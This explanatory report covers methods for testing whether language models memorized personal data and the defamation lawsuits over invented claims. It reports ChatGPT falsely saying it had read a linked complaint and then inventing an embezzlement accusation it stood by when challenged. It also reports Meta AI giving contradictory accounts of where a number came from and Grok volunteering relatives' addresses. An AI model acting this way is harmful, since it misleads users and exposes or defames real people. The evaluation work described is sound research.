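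The passages in that test were 50 tokens long, which hardly anybody could guess, but an answer like "slipped disc" is only two words. For short answers, the control rate may be so high that the worst case contains almost no information. Suppose the model gives at least one true answer in 66 attempts for 90 percent of real people and 74 percent of control names. The formula gives (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), so the model had information about roughly 62 percent of the people. If the control rate is 97 percent instead, there is no evidence that the model had information about anyone. The formula then divides by 0.03, so an error of one percentage point in the 90 percent would move the result by 33 points.

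It also matters whether the user can recognise the true answer. Someone who gets twenty different phone numbers can try them all. A neighbour who gets twenty different diagnoses for Ilse Varnholt learns very little, even if one of them is right. Repeating any of them could still do harm. For facts that are hard to verify, the evaluator should also report how often the model's most frequent answer is right.

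A fair report would give the hit rate on the first attempt and the rate of at least one hit across all attempts, each next to the same rate for control names. Comparing 66 attempts for real people with one attempt for controls would be meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of error to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

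### Email addresses guessed from names

Even an email address can be guessed, because many employers build addresses from names. In 2022, Huang, Shao and Chang, in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested small GPT-Neo models on 3,238 names and addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses because nearly anyone could work those out from the pattern of first name, dot, last name.

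The largest model got 37 percent of the email addresses right when the question included the domain (the part after the @ sign) and five colleagues' addresses as examples. A simple program that applied naming rules got 47 percent. All but 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers followed a standard pattern, so the 37 percent is hardly evidence of memorization.

Their best result without the domain was far lower, at 1.24 percent, or 40 addresses. But it is much better evidence, because they repeated the test with the same number of addresses from outside the training data, and the model got only 0.19 percent right. Using 0.19 percent as the guess rate, the formula gives a *k* of 1.05 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. That suggests the model got about 34 of the 40 addresses right because of its training data, if the two sets were equally easy to guess.

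Those 40 came from a question laid out like the header of a quoted email. The three other layouts that included neither the domain nor any examples produced at most one correct address each. Huang, Shao and Chang concluded that the models had stored many addresses as stretches of text but were poor at connecting an address with its owner. When they gave the largest model the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, it completed 8.8 percent of the addresses, including 42 that fitted no standard pattern.

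Some evaluators would count even a pure guess as a violation. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor whether models comply with regulations, includes an example in which a user asks for an HR director's work email. The model names the company's usual format and concludes that her address is "probably" her first and last name at the company's domain. The example receives the lowest possible score, partly because the model generated inferred contact data. Counting guesses as violations is sensible for judging how a model should behave, but the score can't show whether the model had stored the address.

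Counting guesses can also change which models look safest. The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests whether models keep to limits on how much they reveal from a profile in the prompt. The average violation rate is 1.9 percent when only certain disclosures count, 10 percent when inferences count as well, and 19.9 percent when stereotypes count too. The first two methods rank the models almost identically, but the third gives a substantially different ranking because it largely measures how readily a model produces typical details, such as names. The benchmark therefore leaves stereotypes out of its violation rates.

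### When the question contains the answer

In January 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed *cue-resistant memorization*, a general way to exclude this kind of guessing. A correct answer counts as evidence of memorization only if the prompt didn't already give most of it away. They measure this with an overlap score, which is the length of the longest stretch of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. The score ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, it compares only digits. For email addresses, it drops endings such as ".com", scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by length.

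Suppose the prompt contains Varnholt's full name and the word "email", and her address is her first and last name at gmail.com. All twelve letters before the @ sign are in the prompt, so that part scores 1. Four of the five letters in "gmail" also occur in "email", so that part scores 0.8. The weighted average is (12 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 17, or 0.94, which means the prompt already contains almost the whole address. If her address were a nickname and a number at a small provider, the score would be close to zero, and a correct answer would be hard to explain as a guess.

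Luo and colleagues collected nearly 49,000 combinations of a name, an email address and a phone number in 32 languages. They came from mC4, a public collection of web text on which three models called mGPT were trained. In the main test, the researchers gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data and checked whether it produced that address or number.

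| Model size (parameters) | Emails reproduced | Average overlap, hits / misses | Phone numbers reproduced | Average overlap, hits / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.23% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.89 / 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.19% | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.85 / 0.18 |

Even before correction, the largest model reproduced only about one email address in 93 and one phone number in 430. Nearly all the hits came from prompts that revealed most of the answer. For email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the largest model's phone hits were in French, where the data contained many such near-duplicates.

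This pattern alone doesn't prove that the models were guessing, since a model might also recall an address more easily when the prompt contains part of it. Better evidence comes from a control in which Luo and colleagues ran the same test on 16,826 further cases, after removing every email address that also occurred in the training data. At each level of overlap, the models completed the unseen addresses about as often as the ones from training. In the formula, *a* and *g* were almost equal, so *k* was close to zero.

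They also tried prompts that contained only a person's name, or the name and one other contact detail. With these, the largest model produced the right email address for 0.06 percent of prompts and the right phone number for less than 0.01 percent. All the correct phone numbers were in Russian, and in every case the digits were part of the email address in the prompt.

In a third test, the prompts asked for a list of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 2,074 real phone numbers, only 0.28 percent of the numbers it wrote. A random number is far more likely to match any real number than one particular person's number. If a collection of web pages contains three million of a billion possible numbers, 0.3 percent of random numbers will match one. Without a comparison with random numbers in the same format, we can't tell from the 2,074 matches how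 much the model had memorized.

### How far the result reaches

Luo and colleagues, who presented the study at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does. That seems right for most of the hits in their own data, but it is less convincing as a general conclusion about language models.

The paper's detailed tables include exceptions to its statement that phone hits occur only at high overlap. They list one English number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with 0.33, both from the largest model. The same model reproduced a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced a Lithuanian phone number, also with zero overlap. These are a handful of cases among hundreds of hits, but they are the hardest to attribute to guessing.

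Low overlap is necessary but not sufficient for good evidence of memorization. "Dentist" and "back trouble" share hardly any letters, so a lucky guess that Varnholt has back trouble would pass the test. The overlap score suits email addresses and phone numbers, but the evaluator still needs control names for illnesses, convictions and occupations.

A high overlap doesn't prove that the model guessed. If Varnholt's Gmail address appeared on 500 web pages, a model could have memorized it and could also have worked it out from her name. Luo's method excludes that address from the evidence, so it may undercount what a model has stored. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied addresses that models began to reproduce only after further training on other text. Among addresses with the same first name, it could predict which ones would surface largely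 from their overlap with the later training data. Familiar patterns thus seem to help models recall real addresses as well as invent plausible ones, which makes the two hard to separate.

Other studies have found more memorization. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B blank email headers, which contain no names, and it produced an average of 374 real Enron addresses per run. These made up 7.5 percent of the address-like strings it wrote, compared with 0.3 percent for the smallest model they tested. Some of the real addresses may be lucky combinations of a common name and the company's format, but a naming pattern alone would not easily explain why the models reproduced often-repeated addresses at a far higher rate than those that occurred once. When Luo's group also tested GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, its hits had an average overlap of 0.77 and its misses 0.55, a much smaller gap than in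 the mGPT models.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports an even higher rate. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6 percent of 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses when given the text that preceded each one in the original document. Scoring those cases for overlap would show how many the model could have completed from the prompt alone.

Luo and colleagues studied only what models retain from their first stage of training. Companies also train existing models further on their own records, which is called fine-tuning. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning on sensitive data carries a substantial risk of leaks. The mGPT results therefore don't show that a hospital can safely fine-tune a model on patient letters.

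The largest gap in the evidence is that all the extraction rates above come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably far larger. Within each model family, the larger models generally reproduced more real details, including in Luo's data, where the rate for email addresses rose almost fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models may also be better at guessing, so without a new control, a higher hit rate would not show whether a model had leaked more or guessed better. Outsiders can test a commercial chatbot with control names, but they can't repeat Luo's comparison of seen and unseen addresses unless they know what was in the chatbot's training data.

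## Tracing a true answer to its source

Control names can show that a model did better than guessing, but not where it got the information. Suppose a chatbot writes that Ilse Varnholt slipped a disc while lifting a canoe onto the roof of her car, and she confirms it. Hardly any model would guess the canoe, so the detail had a source. Finding it takes a series of checks. Anyone can run the first ones from a browser, but the later ones need access that usually only the developer has.

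### Four possible sources

The detail may be in the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT, a commercial product, could reproduce real people's contact details from its training data. The chatbot may instead have found the canoe by live search. The search agent in *Profiling for Pennies* built profiles with over 90 percent factual accuracy, each in under ten minutes and for less than three dollars.

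A third possible source is the conversation itself, or stored memory. Many chatbots keep notes on a user's earlier conversations and add them to later ones without showing the user. If Varnholt asked for back exercises in spring and mentioned the canoe, the answer she gets in autumn may only repeat what she said. Evaluators who let volunteers look themselves up in their own accounts can easily mistake this for a leak.

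The last possible source is another user's data. Perhaps her brother told a chatbot about the accident. If the developer then trained a new model on his conversation, the detail about the canoe is in that model's weights, and if he published the conversation as a web page, a search could find it. Otherwise the service would have had to mix up two accounts. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, but the fault was in the website, not the model's output. An evaluator should rule out the other sources before alleging that a service mixed up accounts.

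Some true answers have no single source. *Profiling for Pennies* describes conclusions that an agent draws by combining several harmless posts, none of which contains the conclusion itself. One page might report that a canoe club's treasurer hurt her back loading a boat, and another might list the dentist, Varnholt, as treasurer. Someone looking for a page about Varnholt's slipped disc would not find one.

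### Switching off search and memory

Before changing any settings, the evaluator should save the whole conversation, with the model version, the time and any links, and reread the question to check whether it gave the answer away. Then they can repeat the question with search off, with memory off, and in a new account. They should test each setting many times, starting a new conversation each time, because a model tends to stick to what it has already written.

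Suppose the canoe comes up this often:

| Account | Search | Memory | Answers that mention the canoe, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt's own | on | on | 19 |
| Varnholt's own | off | on | 18 |
| Varnholt's own | off | off | 6 |
| New | off | none | 6 |
| New | on | none | 17 |

In the fourth row, with no search and no history, the model still produced the canoe six times, which suggests that the detail is in its weights. Search and memory could each also supply it, so deleting her chat history or the brother's post would not be enough to stop the model from producing it. The third and fourth rows are similar, which suggests that the memory switch worked. If the canoe had come up much more often in her own account with memory off, something about her, such as a saved instruction or a connected mailbox, would probably still have been reaching the model.

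A detail that disappears when search is off may have come from search, or the model may have stored it and declined to give it, since changing the settings can also change how often a model refuses. A table of real results therefore needs separate columns for refusals and abstentions. In the fourth row, for example, if all 14 responses that omit the canoe were refusals, the model would have mentioned it every time it answered.

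Developers also offer their models through a programming interface, which typically uses search only if the customer's program turns it on. This is a more reliable way to test the model without search than using a switch in an app. But the app may run a different version of the model with different hidden instructions, so failing to get the answer through the interface doesn't rule out that the app's model can produce it without search.

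### Looking for the text in the training data

If the model's weights seem to be the likely source of the answer, the next step is to search the training data for the matching text. A few developers publish this data, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

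A match shows that the model could have learned the detail there, but not that it did, particularly for a short phrase that occurs on thousands of pages. A failed search is weak evidence too, because the post may have used a different word, such as "kayak", or been in another language. The evaluator should try phone numbers with spaces, dots, hyphens and a country code. They also need to search the data from the later stages of training, which may include conversations as well as web pages.

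Many other developers have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An outsider can check whether it captured the brother's post, and when. But companies filter the archive heavily before training, so finding the post there shows only that it was available.

The most direct test is to train the model with the text and without it. Zhang and colleagues call the difference *counterfactual memorization*:

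memorization of a text = average score on it of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

Suppose a developer trains ten small models on data that include the brother's post and ten on data that don't. If the first group mentions the canoe in 12 percent of answers and the second group never does, the post caused the difference. Luo and colleagues compared seen and unseen email addresses in the same model, so one set may have been easier to guess. The developer's comparison avoids this problem because it tests the same fact in both groups and changes only the training data.

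The developer has to remove every copy of the brother's post from the training data. Dozens of sites had copied it, and if those copies all stayed in, the second group might mention the canoe in 11 percent of answers. The model would then seem to have hardly memorized the post, when it had learned the same detail from the copies. Retraining a leading model twenty times to test one fact about a dentist would also cost too much, so developers run such tests on small models or add the text late in training. They must then argue that the full-sized model behaves similarly.

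### Dates and copied mistakes

Dates are easier to check. A model can't have learned in its first stage of training about something that happened after its *cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If Varnholt hurt her back in June and the cutoff was in January, the detail about the canoe must have come from search, from memory or from some later training.

Comparing successive versions of a model is a rough way to test whether the post was the source. If the post went online in 2025, a version with a 2024 cutoff should never mention the canoe, and one with a 2026 cutoff might. The newer version may also mention it because it answers more questions in general, so the evaluator should run the control names on both.

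Mistakes can identify a source better than facts can. Suppose Varnholt had her accident in 2019, but her brother wrote 2018 in a post, while her medical file, her own messages and her friends' posts all have the right year. If the model repeatedly writes 2018, it probably got the story from her brother's post or a copy of it. An evaluator who only marks "2018" as false will miss strong evidence of memorization. Developers can also plant invented details in test documents to trace them, as mapmakers once added fictitious streets to their maps to recognise stolen copies.

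An outdated fact doesn't by itself show whether an answer came from training data or a search. A model that gives an address Varnholt left in 2023 may be reproducing old training data, or it may have found an old page. Deleting the page doesn't immediately show which, because *Profiling for Pennies* found that search services built on language models often kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

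### What outsiders can establish about closed models

An outsider can run the checks on settings, accounts and dates for almost any commercial chatbot, open the links it gives, and look for copied mistakes. They can also test for leaks between accounts by telling the chatbot an invented fact in one account and asking about it in another. They can't search the training data, train a second model with a particular document left out, or read the service's retrieval logs, and they have to trust that turning search off actually disables it.

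Some statistical tests use a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data, but in 2024 Duan and colleagues found that such tests barely beat chance in most of their experiments on large models. Many commercial services also don't disclose the full probabilities.

Asking the chatbot where it got the information doesn't help either, unless it gives a link that the evaluator can open. Its explanation is also generated text, and may not describe how it produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two numbers, they found it working out a rough total and the last digit in parallel. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

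An outsider could therefore reasonably conclude that the model probably memorized the detail about the canoe, because it appeared in a new account with search off and repeated an error in a post from before the cutoff. They would need the developer's help to identify the document the model learned it from.

### Do recalled details repeat?

Repeating a question can also help distinguish a leaked fact from an invented one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, which suggests it was inventing them, since it would probably have repeated the date if it had stored it.

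In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement, *semantic entropy*, in the journal *Nature*. The evaluator collects several answers to one question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "she slipped a disc" and "she has a herniated disc" count as one. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

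*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

added up over all the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Nine that agree and one that differs give 0.33, and ten different answers give 2.30. Without the grouping, ten wordings of the same fact would also score 2.30, and a well-remembered fact would look like a string of inventions.

For biographies, Farquhar's group split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and random guessing would score 0.5. The models are long obsolete, but an outsider can still use the method on a closed chatbot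 because it needs only the text of the answers.

Semantic entropy detects arbitrary inventions, but Farquhar and colleagues said it would not catch errors a model makes consistently. In 2025 Simhi and colleagues found models giving wrong answers with high certainty, including when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, even though the models could produce the right answer in other circumstances. Staufer and Morehouse's audit of names measured agreement among answers differently and also found models converging on wrong ones.

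Recalled details don't always repeat, either. A model may need about six attempts to reproduce a memorized passage, as in Hayes's example. A detail stored that weakly could appear once among five inventions, and the high entropy would make all six answers look invented. So high entropy is a reason to doubt an answer, but a detail that appears only once may still be true and is worth checking.

The settings can also make the answers agree. If the model always picks the most likely next word, all ten answers may be identical whether or not it has any information. With search on, ten answers may agree because they all came from the same page.

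### The stereotype that never varies

Suppose the evaluator asks about Varnholt 20 times in a new account with search off, and asks the same question 20 times about each of 50 control dentists.

| Detail in the answer | Varnholt, 20 attempts | Control dentists, 1,000 attempts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back trouble | 20 | 940 | A stereotype about dentists |
| Slipped disc | 12 | 110 | Some stored information, perhaps |
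| A canoe | 6 | 0 | Stored information |
| Surgery in 2021 | 1 | 9 | Probably an invention |

"Back trouble" is the least informative of the four details, because the model writes the same about nearly every dentist in the controls. An evaluator who looked only at the answers about Varnholt would call it the most reliable memory, since it has a semantic entropy of zero and happens to be true. The canoe is by far the best evidence of memory, although it appears in fewer than a third of those answers.

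Even if no canoe appears in 1,000 control attempts, the true rate may be above zero. If the attempts were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 0.3 percent. But attempts with the same name tend to produce similar answers, so 50 names with 20 attempts each provide less evidence than 1,000 names with one attempt each. The evaluator should also compare only the attempts that produced an answer, because a model may respond "I don't know" to an invented name but give an answer for a half-familiar real one.

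Checking an answer with a second company's chatbot is a poor substitute for testing control names. According to *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026), an article by the Spanish news site Qué!, chatbots keep inventing the same names, such as Marcus Chen. Models that learned from similar text can share a stereotype or produce the same invention, and their agreement then confirms nothing. This may also apply when they agree on digits.

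### A real number under the wrong name

In August 2026 a woman in Spain sent an angry WhatsApp message to what she thought was an online pharmacy, demanding a refund for an order she had placed eight days earlier. The message went to Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer with no connection to the pharmacy. She then sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's. The journalist Pérez Colomé (2026) reported the case in *El extraño caso del hombre*, an article in the newspaper *El País*.

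Other strangers wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash, an order of mangoes in Toledo or a gynaecological laser treatment. By October, Fernando had received at least eight calls and messages. When he could confirm where people had found his number, it was mostly Gemini Flash. But a Russian man looking for work as a cook had got it from ChatGPT, where it appeared next to text in Cyrillic.

There are two main explanations. Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving a number that some web pages associate with businesses, as Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models generated it without any business listing.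 Language models don't choose digits evenly, so some combinations recur. Google also told *El País* that the number might be a hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, and an ordinary Google search for it found nothing.

Spain has roughly 60 million mobile lines and fewer than 200 million possible mobile numbers, so a random number has perhaps a one in three chance of reaching somebody. A single wrong call is therefore no evidence that a model had stored anyone's number. But this man received eight calls. Even if chatbots had given out a million random Spanish mobile numbers in those three months, the chance that any working number would come up eight times is far below one in a billion, so something made his number more likely to come up than others.

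Both explanations predict that, however. Fernando's number is like "back trouble", a stable answer to many similar questions, and the same comparison would help. With search off, an evaluator could ask for the phone numbers of invented pharmacies, restaurants and bicycle shops. If Fernando's number kept appearing, the models could hardly be looking up listings for those businesses, though an old listing copied across many pages could still have made his number a default answer. If the number appeared only with search on, the links might lead to the page it came from. Archived business directories from before 2021 are also worth checking.

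The failed Google search is slight evidence against a live web page as the source, but we can infer little from it about training data from years ago. In the ChatGPT case, two companies' models produced the same number, which may point to a shared source, but different models can also invent the same number. The published evidence doesn't settle the question. Google and OpenAI could probably get much further by searching their training data and retrieval logs.

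In Britain in June 2025, Barry Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp how to contact a train company, and it gave him a private individual's number. It is unclear whether the assistant leaked the number or invented it, although the OECD's incident record is titled *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). The *Guardian* reported that the assistant gave contradictory explanations. At one point it attributed the number to a database, and at another it claimed to have generated a string of digits in the right format. Meta pointed out that the number was publicly available online and that its first five digits matched those of the train company's customer service number.

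The public listing makes memorization or retrieval possible. The shared digits could also mean that the model recalled the beginning of the right number and invented the rest. That would leave six digits, or a million possible endings, and many of those numbers are probably in use. A model can therefore produce a real person's phone number without having stored it.

Eileen Guo described further cases in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. In one, summarised by Gizmodo (2026), a software developer in Israel began to get customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Gizmodo notes that the concern is based on the assumption that such numbers come from personal information in the training data. That may well be right in some cases, but a misdirected call can't show that the number came from there. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, Guo's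 article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

In all these cases, the chatbot made a false claim and harmed somebody's privacy with the same string of digits. The number isn't the pharmacy's, but it is real, and strangers now call its owner. An evaluator who checks the claim only against the pharmacy's website will mark it "false" and never learn about Fernando. It is better to record both whether the detail is true of the person or business in the question and whether it belongs to somebody else. For phone numbers, the second may have to stay unknown, since calling to check would repeat the harm.

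The customers lost some privacy as well. The woman who asked about laser treatment sent Fernando her name, her photograph and details of her menopause symptoms, believing she was writing to a clinic. He blocked her number straight away.

### Home addresses from Grok

Dupré's test of Grok in December 2025 shows the same problem with addresses. Of the 33 queries, ten returned a current home address, seven returned an old one, and about a dozen returned details of other people.

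Grok cited a data broker for at least some of the addresses, which is direct evidence of a source. For the rest, Sherman considers old personal websites and public social media pages possible sources too. Dupré reports that in one case Grok listed a person's previous addresses alongside the correct current one. The age of an address doesn't distinguish search from memorization in this test, because a search can find former addresses as easily as current ones. A recent move would be more informative, because if Grok gave the new address of someone who moved after its training cutoff, it must have looked the address up.

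Grok often returned lists of people with similar names and their supposed addresses, followed by a request for more information to narrow the search. Twice it offered a choice of two lists, one of which contained the target's current address. Such lists complicate scoring because a list of twenty addresses has twenty chances to include the right one, much like twenty attempts at the same question, and the user may not be able to tell which address is correct. An evaluator should therefore report how many addresses each answer contained, and count a hit within a list separately from a single correct address.

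The other entries on a list need labels as well. An address that really belongs to a namesake is a wrong answer about the target, but the namesake has lost as much privacy as if someone had asked for them by name. Without Dupré asking, Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. A count based on the 33 people in the questions leaves out these relatives and namesakes.

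## When the claim is false: defamation cases

Some false claims have no source because the model invented them. If a chatbot tells Ilse Varnholt's patients that she has hepatitis B and they leave her practice, she can consider suing its developer for defamation, publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. Few courts have ruled on such claims. *Walters v. OpenAI* is the case closest to a failed refusal. ChatGPT told a journalist that it could not do what he wanted, but he kept asking, and it then accused a radio host of a crime. OpenAI won in May 2025. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a suit against Google go ahead, on quite different facts.

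### What the claimant has to prove

The rules differ between American states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm. Judges developed these requirements for people who write on purpose, and the requirements fit generated text badly.

A false statement isn't enough for defamation if no reasonable reader would take it as fact. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a magazine parody because the jury thought nobody would read it literally. A chatbot's answer about hepatitis reads like an encyclopedia entry, so readers may take it as fact. Developers reply that users see an on-screen warning about errors.

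Publication means that at least one person other than the subject received the statement. A newspaper's readers all get the same words, and anyone can look them up later, but a chatbot composes each answer separately and shows it to one user. Varnholt may never find out what her patients read. If she asks the chatbot herself, she learns what it can write, but not whether anyone else has seen it. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, OpenAI at first argued that ChatGPT's output doesn't count as publication at all.

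Fault is the hardest part. A private person such as Varnholt usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, a standard the US Supreme Court set in 1964, by proving with clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require spite. It depends on what somebody was thinking, and usually nobody at an AI company has seen the sentence before the user does.

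The claimant also needs harm, though many states presume it when the statement is an accusation of crime. (Another open question is whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, covers text that a company's own model writes. Neither of the two American rulings turned on it.)

### Three requests to read one link

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on SAF's board and already had its press release and the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) follows the chat log row by row. It is one party's account, but the judge's order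 describes the same sequence of events.

Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then opened a new conversation, gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read or retrieve documents, which was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This reply was an abstention rather than a refusal, because no rule forbade the summary and the model didn't have the text.

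Riehl sent the link again by itself. This time ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have read the document and described a lawsuit that accused SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer, without giving a name, of embezzlement. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link. It said yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT wrote one.

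Walters had never been SAF's treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. (Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* wrongly reports that ChatGPT had called him a plaintiff.) But his name probably didn't come up at random. Walters was a spokesperson for SAF, so the training data presumably mentioned the two together, which would make his name a likely way to complete a sentence about an SAF lawsuit.

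Without using any trick, Riehl sent the same link three times, and ChatGPT's answers went from a correct "cannot" to an invented crime. He then checked the case number ChatGPT had supplied and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked about news reports, he got the reply that the model's knowledge ended in September 2021. Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF, told him that the story was completely made up. When Riehl confronted ChatGPT, its response was still that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

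Riehl knew within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters both retyped his requests word for word and could not reproduce the error. That fits an arbitrary invention better than a stored falsehood, although two failed attempts are weak evidence.

### Why Walters lost

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because no disputed fact could change the result. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sets out three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

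The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have thought ChatGPT was communicating actual facts. It had responded that it could not open the link, and the lawsuit was newer than its training data. OpenAI warned of errors in its terms of use and in a line below the text box, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT write fiction before. He also admitted he had not believed the accusation.

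The record on that last point is more mixed than the ruling suggests. Riehl testified that at one stage he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI argues in a footnote that no reasonable user would have read the output that way and that Walters had not based his claim on that reading. But Riehl searched the web for embezzlement accusations against his friend, which he had little reason to do if he was certain from the start that the output was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's ruling that a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". On that reasoning, somebody who checks a shocking claim because it might be true counts as somebody who didn't believe it. Many of Varnholt's patients would go to another dentist without checking.

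The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had fallen short of it. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because anyone operating a language model would be liable for its every mistake, however careful they had been. She also found that Walters was a public figure. His show, by his own account, draws 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and, as AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains, knowing that a model sometimes errs is different from knowing that a specific output is probably false. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received was probably false.

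An outside group had urged the court to draw much the same distinction. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports the group's suggestion that a claimant should identify a design decision that would have prevented the output. That seems fairer than asking whether anyone at the company knew about one sentence, and it would let claimants use evaluations as evidence. If tests showed that a developer could have halved the convictions its model invented by using a known method and chose not to, a private claimant would have the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked.

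The third ground was damages. Walters testified that the output had not harmed him and that he was not claiming it had. This testimony also defeated his argument that the court should presume harm from an accusation of crime. He could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia law allows them for defamation only if the claimant has first asked for a correction or retraction, and he never had.

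Law professor Eric Goldman argues on his blog that the case is too weak to teach much. Walters didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, so the finding that the company led the industry in reducing errors rests on one side's evidence. Goldman adds that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which a court then judges it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that a claim on the same facts would succeed in England either, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation. A statement can hardly cause such harm if its only reader doesn't believe it. Tedone expects the harder cases to involve people who relied on an answer or spread it.

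### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) accuses the company of spreading lies about him through its AI products for nearly two years.

In December 2023, he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. He complained again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

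The suit is based on 22 outputs from the ten weeks after the second notice. They include claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had a 2001 assault conviction, that he had stalked an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the AI also made up sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard, but the judge treats Bard's statements as background.

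Four of the 22 place him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had sued Meta in April 2025 over the same false claim by its chatbot.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the suit. Her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), depends heavily on the stage the case had reached. On a motion to dismiss in Delaware, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, draws every reasonable inference in the claimant's favour and decides only whether the claimant could possibly succeed, not whether success is likely.

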